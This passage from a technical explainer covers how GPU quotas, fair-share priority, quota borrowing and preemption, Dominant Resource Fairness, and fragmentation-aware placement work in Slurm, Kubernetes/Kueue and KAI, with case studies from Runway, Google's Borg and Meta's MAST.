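The limit has to be on the QOS itself. Gil first added "NoDecay" to the cluster's existing QOSs but left the limit on the account. In his test, the account had a limit of 4,100 processor-minutes, and he had reset its recorded usage to zero. The QOS had a usage total of 4,227, but a new job started even though that total was above the limit. Smith (2020), in *NoDecay on accounts (or on GrpTRESMins in general)*, had already reached the same conclusion at the University of Nevada, Reno, and expected so many separate QOSs to be hard to manage.

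A job can have only one QOS, so if a member submits a test under a "development" QOS, Slurm doesn't count it towards the project's total. Gil got the limit to work only by giving up the use of several QOSs. A centre that chooses this method should also turn on the "qos" option and prevent members from selecting a different QOS to avoid the limit.

### Lower limits and unnamed GPU types

When an administrator lowers a limit, the new value applies to new jobs at once, but SchedMD notes that Slurm doesn't cancel running jobs to meet it. If the student is using 32 GPUs when her cap drops to 8, her running jobs can continue until they finish. If jobs can run for up to 24 hours, hers could use up to 768 more GPU-hours. This is usually right, because a routine budget cut shouldn't destroy a day's work. An administrator who needs the GPUs immediately, perhaps because someone has stolen a password,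 also has to cancel the jobs.

Slurm applies a limit on a particular GPU model only to requests that name the model. Suppose a cluster has both A100s and H100s, and each user is limited to one H100. A user who asks for two H100s has to wait, but one who asks for two GPUs without naming a model may get two H100s. SchedMD calls this a design limitation.

The solution is a small program, of which SchedMD supplies an example, that checks each job on submission and rejects any GPU request that doesn't name a model. A centre can also correct some requests instead of refusing them. At North Carolina State University, each group has one account for ordinary processors and one for GPUs, and the cluster automatically charges each job to the right one, according to the university's *What the Cluster Does Automatically*.

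Requests that don't name a GPU model can also distort usage records. If a centre tracks A100s and H100s separately but doesn't track GPUs in general, Slurm may record such a request under the wrong model. SchedMD recommends considering the same kind of submission check on clusters with mixed GPUs.

### Kubernetes caps requests but keeps no balance

Kubernetes has a simpler control, the ResourceQuota. An administrator attaches it to a team's namespace. The following line limits the team to 32 GPUs:

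`requests.nvidia.com/gpu: 32`

Work runs in pods. Each pod contains one or more programs and specifies how many GPUs it needs. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas*, the system adds up the GPUs requested by all the namespace's pods that haven't finished. If a new pod would take the total above 32, Kubernetes returns an error instead of creating it.

The Kubernetes quota resembles Slurm's GrpTRES, but Slurm counts only running jobs, whereas Kubernetes also counts pods that are waiting for a machine. Suppose the student creates four pods with 8 GPUs each when the cluster has only 8 GPUs free. One pod runs and three wait, but all four count toward her quota of 32 GPUs. Kubernetes therefore rejects a fifth pod, while Slurm would put a fifth job in the queue.

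The refusal can be hard to spot. People often create a larger object, such as a Deployment, and let Kubernetes create the pods. Kubernetes accepts the Deployment even if the quota blocks some of its pods, so the student has to check the Deployment's status to find out why only some of her programs are running. Add-on software can queue such work and let teams borrow each other's unused quota.

Kubernetes's ResourceQuota has no equivalent of Slurm's GrpTRESMins, which limits total usage over time. *GPU Resource Quotas Not Reporting Values*, from the software company D2iQ, shows a namespace's GPU count rising from 1/3 to 3/3 and falling back to 1/3 as pods start and stop. The quota doesn't record how many GPU-hours those pods used.

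A ResourceQuota does not reserve hardware. Administrators can give out quotas that add up to more GPUs than the cluster has, in which case teams get GPUs first come, first served. If the centre buys more nodes, the quotas stay the same until somebody raises them.

A centre that awards GPU-hours on Kubernetes therefore needs another program to track how many each team has used. The Kubernetes documentation suggests writing a controller, a program that watches usage and adjusts quotas automatically. It could add up each team's GPU-hours and cut its quota to zero when the award ran out. But changing a quota doesn't affect pods that already exist, so the controller would also have to shut those down to stop the team's usage immediately.

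## How can idle quota be lent out and taken back?

A hard quota keeps a team from taking too much of a cluster, but it also keeps the team off GPUs that nobody else wants. Suppose three university teams share 64 GPUs. Astronomy and Biology each have a quota of 24, and Chemistry has 16. If everyone in Biology goes to a conference for a week, 4,032 GPU-hours go unused while Chemistry's jobs wait in the queue. Without quotas, Chemistry could use those GPUs, but Biology might come back to a cluster full of Chemistry's jobs and have no better claim than anyone else to the next free GPU.

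The scheduling study *DeepShare* (2026) notes that strict quotas leave GPUs underused when demand comes in bursts. Open access also causes waste. NVIDIA describes researchers who take more GPUs than they need early in the day so they will still have them later. *Kant* (2025), a scheduler for large AI clusters, offers an isolated mode, in which teams keep strictly to their quotas, and a shared mode, in which they can borrow what others aren't using. Lending is safe for a team only if it can get its GPUs back, and schedulers differ most in how they arrange that.

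### Lending through the queue

With fair share, nobody has to lend anything explicitly, because groups above their target can still run jobs on GPUs that the others leave idle. Slurm's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the original formula:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the group's assigned share of the cluster and U is its share of everyone's recent use. F lies between 0 and 1, and a higher F moves the group's jobs up the queue. For a group with a quarter of the cluster (S = 0.25):

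| Share of recent use (U) | U/S | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 (half its share) | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 (exactly its share) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 (twice its share) | 2 | 0.25 |

With Slurm's default half-life of seven days, last week's GPU-hours count half as much as this week's. Suppose the group used 50 of the 100 GPU-hours that the cluster delivered last week, so that F was 0.25. This week it runs nothing, and other groups use 100. Treating each week as one period:

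U = (0 + ½ × 50) ÷ (100 + ½ × 100) = 25 ÷ 150 = 0.17

F = 2^(−0.17/0.25) = 0.63

If nobody had used the cluster this week, the group's usage and the total would both have halved, so their ratio, U, would still be 0.5. A group therefore recovers its priority only when other groups use the cluster.

The half-life determines how long a big burst counts against a group. Michigan State University uses a half-life of one day, according to MSU ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*. With that setting, the group in the example would be back to an F of about 0.99 after its quiet week. This helps people who compute in bursts, but a group could also take over the machine every Monday and have almost none of that usage count against it by the next. Arizona State University keeps the seven-day half-life but leaves out S. Every user's score halves for each 10,000 core-hours or their equivalent, according to ASU's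 *Slurm Fairshare Score*.

Fair share is usually only one part of a job's priority. The sample settings in Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* give fair share a weight of 10,000 and waiting time a weight of 1,000. With the classic formula, a job from the group with F = 0.25 would get 2,500 points for fair share, and one from a group with F = 0.71 would get about 7,100. Waiting could add at most 1,000 points to the first job, reaching that maximum after two weeks. That isn't enough to overtake the second job, so the heavy user's job has to wait until its group's share of recent use falls or the other group runs out of jobs.

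### Fair Tree ranks labs before people

Slurm replaced the classic formula as its default in version 19.05. The new method, Fair Tree, comes from Brigham Young University, where Cox and Morrison, in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, set out to make every member of an underserved account rank above every member of an overserved one. It starts by comparing accounts at the same level:

Level fair share = S/U

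S is an account's fraction of what those accounts have in total, and U is its fraction of what they use in total. Slurm sorts the accounts by this number, then sorts the users within each account the same way. Each user's final value is their rank divided by the number of users.

Suppose two labs are each entitled to half the cluster. Lab X accounts for 60% of recent use and Lab Y for 40%. Each lab has two members with equal shares, and in each lab one member has done all the computing.

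| Researcher | Classic F | Fair Tree value |
|---|---|---|
| Lab Y, idle member | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Lab Y, heavy user | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Lab X, idle member | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Lab X, heavy user | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The full classic formula combines each person's own use with their lab's, so it ranks Lab X's idle member ahead of Lab Y's heavy user, even though Lab X has used more than its half share. Under Fair Tree, Lab Y's level fair share is 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 and Lab X's is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83, so both members of Lab Y go first.

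Fair Tree suits a university that promises shares to labs, but it disadvantages a new student in a busy lab, who starts near the bottom of the ranking before running any jobs. The ranks also don't show how close the labs are. The last column would be the same if Lab X had used 51% and Lab Y 49%. In *Understanding fairshare factor*, on Slurm's mailing list, Roche (2022) explained that one lab's value kept jumping between about 0.9 and 0.2 because the lab was nearly level with another account and the two kept swapping ranks.

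Under either formula, fair share alone doesn't stop jobs that are already running. If Biology's members return to a full cluster, their jobs may go straight to the front of the queue, but they still have to wait for other people's jobs to finish.

### Borrowing in Kueue

Kueue, an add-on that queues jobs on Kubernetes, lends idle quota under explicit rules. Kueue's *Cluster Queue* describes them. An administrator typically gives each team a cluster queue with a nominal quota, the number of GPUs the team is entitled to use. Cluster queues in the same cohort can borrow each other's unused quota. A borrowing limit caps how far a team can go above its own quota, and a lending limit caps how much of its quota others can use. If the administrator sets neither, a team can borrow everything the rest of the cohort leaves idle.

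*Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) describes how Kueue applies these rules. In each cycle, it takes the first waiting job from every cluster queue, checks which would fit, puts them in order and admits as many as it can. By default, it admits jobs that fit within their team's own quota before jobs that need to borrow.

The three teams are now in one cohort. Biology has a lending limit of 16, so 8 of its GPUs always stay available to it. Chemistry submits many jobs that need 8 GPUs each.

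| Day | Astronomy (quota 24) | Biology (quota 24) | Chemistry (quota 16) | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 | 0 | 40 | 8 |
| Tuesday | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 24 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Thursday | 24 | 24 | 16 | 0 |

On Monday, Astronomy uses 16 GPUs and Biology uses none. Chemistry runs two jobs on its own quota and three more on borrowed GPUs, 8 from Astronomy and 16 from Biology. Biology doesn't lend its other 8 GPUs, so they stay idle.

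On Tuesday, Biology submits a 16-GPU job, which is within its quota of 24. Only 8 GPUs are free, so Kueue stops one of Chemistry's jobs to make room. Astronomy takes back its last 8 GPUs on Wednesday, and Biology does the same on Thursday. Chemistry is then left with its own quota of 16 GPUs, which the other teams can't take.

A team can take back GPUs it has lent only if the administrator has turned reclaiming on. The setting, `reclaimWithinCohort`, is "Never" by default, so on Tuesday Biology's job would have to wait for one of Chemistry's to finish. "LowerPriority" lets an owner stop borrowers' jobs that have a lower priority than its own, and "Any" lets it stop any borrower's job. A department that has promised its teams a minimum should use "Any", because otherwise a borrower with high-priority jobs can keep another team's GPUs.

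According to Kueue's *Preemption*, when Kueue can stop any of several jobs to make room, it considers jobs from borrowing queues first, then those with the lowest priority, then those it admitted most recently. After choosing enough jobs, it checks the list again and removes any that it doesn't need to stop.

Stopping the newest job usually wastes the least work, but the loss can still be large. If one of Chemistry's 8-GPU jobs has run for 20 hours without saving a checkpoint, stopping it wastes 160 GPU-hours. With hourly checkpoints, the loss is at most 8 GPU-hours. The risk is especially high for large jobs on borrowed GPUs. If Chemistry had used its 40 GPUs for a single job, Kueue would have stopped the whole job to meet Biology's request on Tuesday, although Biology was only 8 GPUs short.

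Some organisations give one type of workload no quota at all. In Alauda's *Preemptible TrainJobs with Kueue, Checkpointing, and Inference Coexistence*, the programs that serve a company's AI models have the entire GPU quota. Training has none, so it borrows GPUs when customers aren't using them and resumes from a checkpoint after an eviction. This suits training that can wait, although a month of heavy customer demand could stop it completely.

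### Lending less, or paying the lender

Evictions would be rarer if the scheduler lent only GPUs that their owners were unlikely to want back soon. *GFS* (2025) predicts each organisation's peak demand over the next few hours, adds up the peaks, and lends only the GPUs that should be left. This is cautious, because organisations seldom all peak at the same time. Two teams that each need 40 GPUs at different hours would block all lending on an 80-GPU cluster that is never more than half full. GFS can partly correct for this by lending more when borrowers' queues grow and less when owners' jobs suffer.

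Owners also have little reason to lend if they get nothing for it. A team that expects to wait to get its GPUs back may prefer to keep them busy with trivial jobs. *Credit Fairness* (2026) discusses schemes that reward the lender. A team earns credits when others borrow its GPUs and spends them when it borrows, so lending its GPUs during the week of the conference would give Biology a stronger claim on spare GPUs later.

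### Why large jobs can wait forever

A scheduler that looks only at the present can be perfectly fair at every moment and still starve one team for weeks. NVIDIA's *Ensuring Balanced GPU Allocation in Kubernetes Clusters with Time-Based Fairshare* illustrates this with a 100-GPU cluster. A language-model team has 30 guaranteed GPUs and a computer-vision team has 20. The other 50 form a surplus that both can use, with equal weight:

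share of surplus = surplus × team's weight ÷ total weight = 50 × ½ = 25 GPUs

The language-model team uses 10 of its GPUs around the clock to serve customers. Occasionally it also wants to train a model on 60 GPUs, using its other 20 and 40 from the surplus. But its share of the surplus is 25, and the scheduler doesn't lend it more while the vision team has jobs waiting. The vision team always has jobs waiting because it runs a steady stream of smaller experiments. The training job therefore never starts, even though the language-model team hasn't used any of the surplus.

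If two teams have equal weights, no surplus GPUs and jobs waiting, NVIDIA's older method breaks the tie by queue age, then by alphabetical order, so the same team wins every time.

NVIDIA's open-source KAI scheduler can now take past use into account. It compares the surplus each team used over a period, one week by default, with what the team's weight entitled it to. It then raises the effective weight of teams that got too little and lowers that of teams that got too much. A setting called the K-value controls the strength of this correction, which doesn't affect guaranteed GPUs.

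In the example, the vision team has been using the surplus all week, so the language-model team's effective weight rises. For 40 surplus GPUs to fit within its share, the formula requires a weight four times the vision team's:

50 × 4/5 = 40 GPUs

The training job then starts, bringing the language-model team to 70 GPUs, including the 10 for customers. The vision team keeps its guaranteed 20 GPUs and 10 from the surplus.

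As the training job runs, the language-model team's recorded use grows and the advantage gradually moves back to the vision team. NVIDIA expects the two to take turns. Equal weights entitle each team to an average of 25 surplus GPUs, which the language-model team would reach by using 40 GPUs for five eighths of the time. Based on that entitlement, if the vision team always has work, the training job should average about 15 hours a day in the long run, so a ten-day run would take about sixteen days. It should do better at first because the language-model team left part of its share unused the previous week. NVIDIA's own demonstration used a simulator, so it shows how the method is designed to behave but not how well it would work on a busy real cluster.

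Taking turns means stopping jobs. The scheduler described in NVIDIA's *How the Scheduler Works* lets a job use GPUs beyond its team's guarantee only if the scheduler can stop that job. An administrator can set a minimum running time during which the scheduler won't stop such jobs. This minimum should be longer than the interval between checkpoints, since otherwise the scheduler could keep stopping a job before it had saved any progress. But the minimum also makes owners wait to get their GPUs back, and NVIDIA warns that this can cause serious delays for interactive work and customer-facing services that need GPUs immediately.

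NVIDIA also measures use against the cluster's capacity, whereas Slurm's classic formula measures it against the total used by all groups. Suppose a group with a quarter share of the cluster was the only user for a month and kept a tenth of the GPUs busy. Slurm would record U = 1 and give the group an F of only 0.06, although it had delayed nobody. NVIDIA's method would record 10% use, well below the group's 25% share.

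Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* is a milder way to take past use into account. It tracks the past use of the local queues that feed one cluster queue, and admits jobs first from those that have used less. Red Hat (2026) points out that it doesn't stop running jobs, unlike Kueue's other form of fair sharing. A team that submits 100 jobs at once might otherwise get all of them admitted before the usage records are updated, so Kueue adds a penalty to the team's record as soon as each job counts towards its usage.

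### When jobs need more than GPUs

So far we have assumed that only GPUs are scarce, but jobs also need processor cores and memory. A group that trains image models may need many GPUs and few cores, while a group that trains software agents in simulated worlds may need one GPU and dozens of cores. Giving each group half the GPUs would leave the second group with GPUs it can't use.

*Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) gives the usual answer. A group's dominant resource is the one it holds the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its dominant share. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) tries to equalize the groups' dominant shares by starting the next job from the group with the smallest one whenever resources become free.

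Here is an invented cluster, with what each group's typical job needs:

| Resource | Whole cluster | One image job | One simulation job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 40 | 4 (10%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Processor cores | 320 | 8 (2.5%) | 32 (10%) |
| Memory | 4,000 GB | 200 GB (5%) | 100 GB (2.5%) |

Each job takes 10% of its group's dominant resource, so DRF gives both groups the same number of jobs. They can run eight each:

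GPUs: 8 × 4 + 8 × 1 = 40

Cores: 8 × 8 + 8 × 32 = 320

The image group holds 80% of the GPUs and the simulation group holds 80% of the cores. If the university had given each group half the cluster, each could have run only five jobs. They gain this much because their jobs need nearly opposite mixes of GPUs and cores. If both groups ran image jobs, DRF would give each half the GPUs.

Ghodsi and colleagues proved that DRF has four useful properties:

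- Sharing incentive: no group does worse than it would with an equal slice of every resource.
- Strategy-proofness: no group can get more by lying about what its jobs need.
- Envy-freeness: no group would rather have another group's resources than its own.
- Pareto efficiency: the scheduler can't give one group more without taking something from another.

The second is the most useful on a real cluster. Suppose the simulation group claims that each job needs 64 cores instead of 32. DRF then counts each of its jobs as 20% of the cluster's cores and starts only half as many of them as image jobs, so the group gets four jobs instead of eight.

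Other plausible rules fail this test. Ghodsi and colleagues compared DRF with a market in which each user starts with an equal share of every resource and trades. In their example, a user whose tasks needed 3 processors and 1 GB of memory could raise her share of the processors from 55% to 60% by claiming to need 2 GB. A rule that equalizes the sum of each user's percentage shares fails in another way, because it can leave a user with less than she would get from half of the cluster.

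The proof assumes that jobs use resources in fixed proportions and that the scheduler can divide resources into arbitrarily small amounts, but resources for real GPU jobs can't be divided that finely. The proof also covers only a single division of the cluster. When demands change from day to day and the scheduler takes earlier allocations into account, users can sometimes gain a little by misreporting.

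Both Kubernetes schedulers use Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF). KAI Scheduler lists it as a feature, and Kueue applies it only to what teams use above their nominal quotas, according to its *Releases*. When this option is on in Kueue, a team can stop other teams' jobs that run on borrowed capacity to get its fair share of what is spare; otherwise, teams borrow on a first-come, first-served basis.

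Two teams could then waste a lot of GPU time if they kept stopping each other's jobs. Kueue's *Fair Sharing* proves that two jobs in different teams can't do this. A job can replace another team's job only if its own team's dominant share of borrowed resources would still be smaller than the other team's is now. Suppose team B's share is 30% with its job running, and team A's share would be 25% if its job replaced B's, so A can stop B's job. For B to take the GPUs back, its share would have to rise to 30% again, which is more than A's 25%, so Kueue doesn't allow it. The proof doesn't yet cover cohorts inside other cohorts, which a university might use to group labs by department.

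### What each method promises

| Method | A minimum now? | A proportion over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quotas without lending | Yes | No |
| Slurm fair share | No | Roughly, if the group keeps submitting jobs |
| Kueue borrowing with reclaiming on | Yes, once it has stopped borrowers' jobs | No |
| Kueue borrowing with the default setting | No, the owner waits for borrowers to finish | No |
| KAI with time-based fair share | Yes | Roughly, for the surplus |
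| DRF by itself | No | No |

Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) is only a method for comparing groups that need different resources. It must be combined with quotas to guarantee each group a minimum, or with usage records to balance shares over time.

In the table, "now" includes any wait for a minimum running time to pass, and it applies only if the free GPUs are where the job can use them.

KAI offers the strongest guarantees, but a cluster can only honor them without losing much work if its jobs can stop and resume. A team that serves customers needs a guaranteed minimum number of GPUs. For most training, a proportional share of GPU time is enough, and it lets the operator leave running jobs alone. A university whose researchers rarely save checkpoints is probably better off with Slurm's fair share, which Harvard's Kempner Institute uses, than with a system that constantly moves GPUs between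 teams.

The choice affects how the student with four models to train should write her program. Under fair share, her 16-GPU job may wait a day to start, but it will usually run until its time limit. On borrowed GPUs in Kueue, it could start this afternoon and be evicted tonight. If she saves a checkpoint every hour, she loses at most 16 GPU-hours of work in an eviction, and borrowing will often get her results sooner.

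## Why can a team with unused quota still wait for GPUs?

A quota sets only the number of GPUs a team can use. After checking a training job against the quota, the scheduler still has to find enough working GPUs that are free at the same time and have fast enough connections to each other.

Suppose a lab has an unused quota of 16 GPUs on a cluster of eight nodes with eight GPUs each, where two GPUs are free on every node:

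8 × 2 = 16 free GPUs

The lab's program needs two whole nodes. Its quota is large enough and the cluster has enough free GPUs in total, but no node is empty, so the job can't start. If a colleague now submits a job for one GPU, that job starts at once, and the lab may think the colleague jumped the queue.

### Gang scheduling, fragmentation and topology

Gang scheduling, which starts all parts of a job together or not at all, also prevents deadlock. Suppose 16 GPUs are free and two 16-GPU jobs arrive together. If the scheduler handed out GPUs one at a time, each job might get eight and wait forever for the other's eight.

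Fragmentation means that the free GPUs are spread across nodes in groups too small for the waiting jobs. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) gives the example of three nodes with 3, 5 and 2 free GPUs. A job made of two 4-GPU parts needs eight of those ten GPUs, but it can't start because only one node has room for a part. Mamirov distinguishes this from fragmentation inside a single GPU, where a program uses only some of the chip's memory or computing power. Fragmentation between nodes has become the bigger problem as jobs have grown. At Alibaba, according to *GFS*, 80% of requests in July 2020 were for part of a GPU. By October 2024 nearly all were for whole GPUs, and 70% were for a full eight-GPU node.

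Topology is the layout of the connections between GPUs. GPUs in one node exchange data at terabytes per second, while traffic between nodes goes through slower, shared switches. The scheduler in *Kant* therefore looks first for nodes on the same local switch, then for nodes that share a switch one level up, and so on. When the free nodes are poorly connected, a job can either start on them or wait for better ones. Waiting three hours would be worthwhile if a poor layout would slow a 72-hour run by 10%, or about seven hours, but not for a ten-minute test.

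Other shortages can make a free GPU unusable. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* cites an earlier study of Alibaba's clusters, which found idle GPUs on machines with no spare CPU cores to go with them, and other GPUs that users had reserved but weren't using.

Waits can be long even when much of the hardware is free. In the Alibaba cluster of 10,365 GPUs that *GFS* describes, 8-GPU tasks waited a median of 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as 1-GPU tasks. On average, about a quarter of the cluster's A100s had no job assigned.

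### Measuring fragmentation

To separate a shortage of GPUs from a shortage of usable groups of them, *Kant* combines occupancy at a given moment, which it calls the allocation ratio, with a second measure:

Node fragmentation ratio = partly filled nodes ÷ all nodes

The example cluster has 48 GPUs in use. Suppose the same jobs could fit into six full nodes:

| | Two free GPUs on every node | Six full nodes, two empty |
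|---|---|---|
| Free GPUs | 16 | 16 |
| Allocation ratio | 75% | 75% |
| Fragmentation ratio | 100% | 0% |
| Can the two-node job start? | No | Yes |

A manager who looks only at the allocation ratio can't tell these two clusters apart. The fragmentation ratio is crude too, because it counts a node with one free GPU the same as a node with four, which can take many more kinds of job. *Kant* therefore also recommends tracking waiting times by job size, and how many more nodes and network groups each job uses than it ideally would.

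The scheduler isn't always to blame for a partly filled node. If every node in the example runs one 6-GPU job, no two of those jobs fit on the same node, and the free GPUs have to stay scattered. If every node runs three 2-GPU jobs instead, better placement could have left two nodes empty. Zhou and Wu measure the avoidable part:

scheduler-induced fragmentation = (partly filled nodes − the fewest possible for the same jobs) ÷ all nodes

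This is (8 − 8) ÷ 8 = 0% for the 6-GPU jobs and (8 − 0) ÷ 8 = 100% for the 2-GPU jobs.

### How much better placement helps

The usual remedy is to fill partly used nodes before using empty ones. ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications company that developed *Kant*, tested this on an 8,000-GPU cluster used mainly to train language models. Compared with the cluster's original scheduler, this packing method cut the average fragmentation ratio from 8.5% to below 1%. The median allocation ratio rose by about 4.6%, and average waits fell for jobs of every size. If the 4.6% means percentage points, roughly 370 more GPUs were in use at a typical moment.

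Packing can't undo fragmentation that appears later, when jobs finish at different times. For that, the scheduler has to move running jobs. In the example with 2-GPU jobs, it could clear two nodes by moving their six jobs into the gaps on the other six nodes. Zhou and Wu measured about eight seconds for a move on their own cluster. At that speed, the six moves would cost:

6 jobs × 2 GPUs × 8 seconds = 96 GPU-seconds

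Leaving 16 GPUs idle for an hour wastes 600 times as much GPU time as the six moves would use. Moves could take much longer elsewhere. At Meta, just setting up a job's containers (the packaged environments its programs run in) takes a median of 150 seconds. Even with that delay, the six moves would use only half a GPU-hour, as long as all six programs can save their state and restart.

The COMPASS-ABS scheduler makes such moves whenever jobs end and leave avoidable gaps. It places jobs in blocks of two, four or eight GPUs and fills the remaining space with 1-GPU jobs. Zhou and Wu prove that if the mix of job sizes meets a certain condition, this method never leaves more than two avoidable partly filled nodes in the whole cluster. The condition held all day on 487 of the 564 days they replayed from one company's records, and on all 552 days from another's.

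They compared COMPASS-ABS with six other schedulers. In simulations of the two sets of records, it cut the average time from submission to completion by at least 212 and 135 seconds respectively relative to the best rival, and raised GPU utilisation by at least 0.7% and 2%. On a physical cluster with an artificial workload, it saved at least 736 seconds and raised utilisation by at least 16%. The average savings of two or three minutes in the simulations are small, but they obscure the effect on large jobs, which are the worst affected by blocking. In one simulated 90-minute period, most of the blocked jobs needed more than 30 empty nodes. The other schedulers generally left only 20 to 30 empty and kept jobs blocked throughout, although there were nearly always enough idle GPUs in total. With COMPASS-ABS, jobs were blocked for about ten minutes in total.

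### Which job should go next?

A scheduler also has to decide what to do when the first job in the queue doesn't fit. If it keeps strict order and makes the jobs behind wait, GPUs sit idle. If it lets smaller jobs go ahead, they may keep taking the GPUs that the large job needs. ZTE compared these options on its 8,000-GPU cluster. Letting small jobs pass freely kept more GPUs busy than strict order, but the waits for 1,024- and 2,048-GPU jobs grew significantly. Backfill, a compromise, lets small jobs pass until the large one has waited for a set time, then stops some of them to make room. *Kant* reports that backfill raised the share of GPU-hours in use by about 3.6% over strict order, with little change in waiting times.

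Mamirov tested similar policies in a simulation of 1,000 jobs on eight nodes of eight GPUs. First come, first served used 45% of the GPUs. Favouring small jobs raised this to 67% but left 156 jobs waiting for more than half an hour. His best policy, which combined several factors, reached 78% and left 12 jobs waiting that long.

That policy still puts large jobs at a disadvantage. It multiplies a job's score by 1 ÷ (1 + GPUs ÷ 4), which is 0.8 for a 1-GPU job and 0.2 for a 16-GPU job. Waiting can at most double the score, so after half an hour the 16-GPU job has 0.4 and still ranks below a new 1-GPU job of the same length. The published formula for waiting is also flawed, because with the default settings a job's score drops by two thirds after five minutes in the queue and takes another ten minutes to recover.

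### Runway's experience

Runway, which trains AI models that generate video, has published an account of how available quota can differ from available hardware. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) explains how the company uses Kueue, the add-on that checks quotas before Kubernetes places a job.

Important teams and projects each have a reserved queue with a guaranteed number of GPUs. These queues can't borrow. A shared default queue has a small quota of its own and borrows whatever the reserved queues leave idle. In the company's example, team A uses 64 of its 80 GPUs, team B uses 24 of its 40, and team C uses none of its 32. The default queue can therefore borrow:

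16 + 16 + 32 = 64 GPUs

People use other teams' idle GPUs for experiments and evaluations that can tolerate interruption. When the owner wants its GPUs back, Kueue stops jobs in the default queue. Kafonek and Dorsey compare this to a car park where anyone can use an empty reserved space but gets towed when the permit holder arrives.

Runway says that the system raised GPU utilisation by more than 20 percentage points and that its utilisation is now about twice the industry norm. It doesn't give the starting level, the period or the method of measurement. Published estimates of the norm range from 5% to 50%, so "twice the norm" could mean anything from about 10% to 100%. Runway's account of what went wrong is more useful, since a company has little reason to invent such problems.

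The most confusing fault occurs when Kueue lists a job as "admitted" while Kubernetes lists it as "Pending". Kueue has found enough quota, but Kubernetes can't find suitable machines. This can happen because the quotas add up to more GPUs than the cluster has, because system programs or debugging sessions are using GPUs that Kueue doesn't count, or because the job asks for a kind of node that isn't available. Kafonek and Dorsey found that showing both systems' records side by side helped their operators more than any other improvement to the tools.

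Taking GPUs back is also slow. The owner's job can start 20 to 30 minutes after Kueue decides to stop a borrower, because programs need time to shut down cleanly and one eviction may lead to others. If 64 GPUs sat idle for the full 30 minutes, the cluster would lose 32 GPU-hours. That is only 2% of the 1,536 GPU-hours gained by lending them for a day, so lending clearly benefits the company as a whole. But it is worse for a researcher who may have to wait that long to run a ten-minute test on her own team's GPUs.

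Kueue's priorities determine which jobs it admits and stops first. Kubernetes has separate priorities that determine which programs it removes from a node to make room for others. As part of the solution, Runway gives everything in the default queue a Kubernetes priority of −500, compared with 0 for reserved work, so that borrowers leave quickly. A researcher who raises the Kueue priority of a job running on borrowed GPUs may still lose them, because the job's Kubernetes priority hasn't changed.

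Runway keeps its quotas and its list of machines in separate configuration files. An automated check now blocks any change that would push total reservations above the cluster's fixed capacity. Kafonek and Dorsey say that it has prevented more incidents than any other check. It takes little effort, and any centre that guarantees GPUs should have one. But it only compares totals, so the cluster with two free GPUs on every node would pass, as would a cluster where a node broke down an hour after the check.

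### Jobs that get GPUs and still don't start

A program may still fail to run after it has been placed on a machine, because the machine has to download the software, start the container and prepare it. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* examined 40 million records from Alibaba and found that in 52.7% of them the program never became ready, although in all but one case the machine had enough GPUs for the request. The figure is a share of records and doesn't measure how much GPU time was lost.

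The study then trained a model to predict which jobs would get ready, using nine facts such as the type of job, its expected duration and the GPU model. In a replay of the records, admitting the most promising jobs first cut the share of GPUs held by jobs that never got ready from 44% to 27%. The replay assumes that the order of admission doesn't affect whether a job succeeds or fails. Using this method on a real cluster would also raise a question of fairness, because two labs with the same quota could wait for very different lengths of time if other people's jobs of the same type as one lab's had often failed.

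### How Google and Meta handled the gap

Google separated quota from scheduling long before the current demand for GPUs. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes the system that ran the company's services. On Borg, a team bought quota for specific amounts of processor time, memory and other resources, at a given priority and usually for several months. Borg rejected a job immediately if the team had too little quota. Priority then determined which admitted jobs got machines, and a high-priority job could stop a lower-priority one.

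Google limited the total quota for important "production" work to the resources each cluster had. Verma and colleagues write that a team with enough of this quota could expect its job to run, "modulo fragmentation and constraints". This was Google's strongest assurance, but a job that didn't fit on the available machines could still have to wait.

At lower priorities, Google deliberately sold more quota than its machines could supply. Many teams bought more than they needed in case they grew, and overselling let others use the spare capacity. At the lowest priority, everyone had unlimited quota but no guarantee of getting machines. This is sensible as long as users know whether their quota is guaranteed. It is also compatible with Runway's check, because Runway checks guaranteed GPUs and Google oversold quota that carried no guarantee.

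Google also had to stop evictions from spreading. A job that lost its machine might evict a slightly less important one, which might then evict a third. Borg prevented most of this by not letting production jobs evict each other.

At Meta, a team could wait because the free GPUs were in a different region from its data. Users had to choose a region for their data and run their training there. In the most overloaded region, GPU demand from high-priority jobs was 2.63 times the supply, while other regions could have spare capacity. *MAST* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scheduler that Meta built to fix this. Researchers submit a job without choosing a region, and the scheduler looks for the best place among all the regions that have both the job's data and suitable GPUs. With the scheduler, the ratio of demand to supply in the most overloaded region fell to 0.98.

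GPUs are only useful in the same region as the training data, because the network between regions is about ten times slower than the one within a region. Meta therefore copies data to several regions in advance, which increases the storage it needs by 75% to 125%. It accepts the extra storage because GPUs cost much more. Choudhury and colleagues report that jobs occupy 98% of the available GPU-hours, but they don't say how heavily those jobs use the GPUs.

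They also replayed eight hours of jobs in a simulator to compare MAST with a simpler scheduler that sent each job to the region with the lowest ratio of demand to supply. MAST missed its service targets for fewer than 1.3% of jobs. The simpler scheduler missed them for up to half of the high-priority jobs at busy times, because it often chose a region where those jobs couldn't displace less important work.

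At Meta, quota gives a team priority for GPUs. The MAST scheduler aims to start a team's jobs within a certain time while the team is below its quota, and gives any further jobs the lowest priority. Meeting that target depends on being able to preempt, or stop, other people's jobs, and the average job is preempted once. Stopping jobs takes time, so preemption accounts for much of the delay before a new job starts. Setting up the containers then takes more than seven minutes for the slowest 1% of jobs, and ten minutes or longer for the largest language models.

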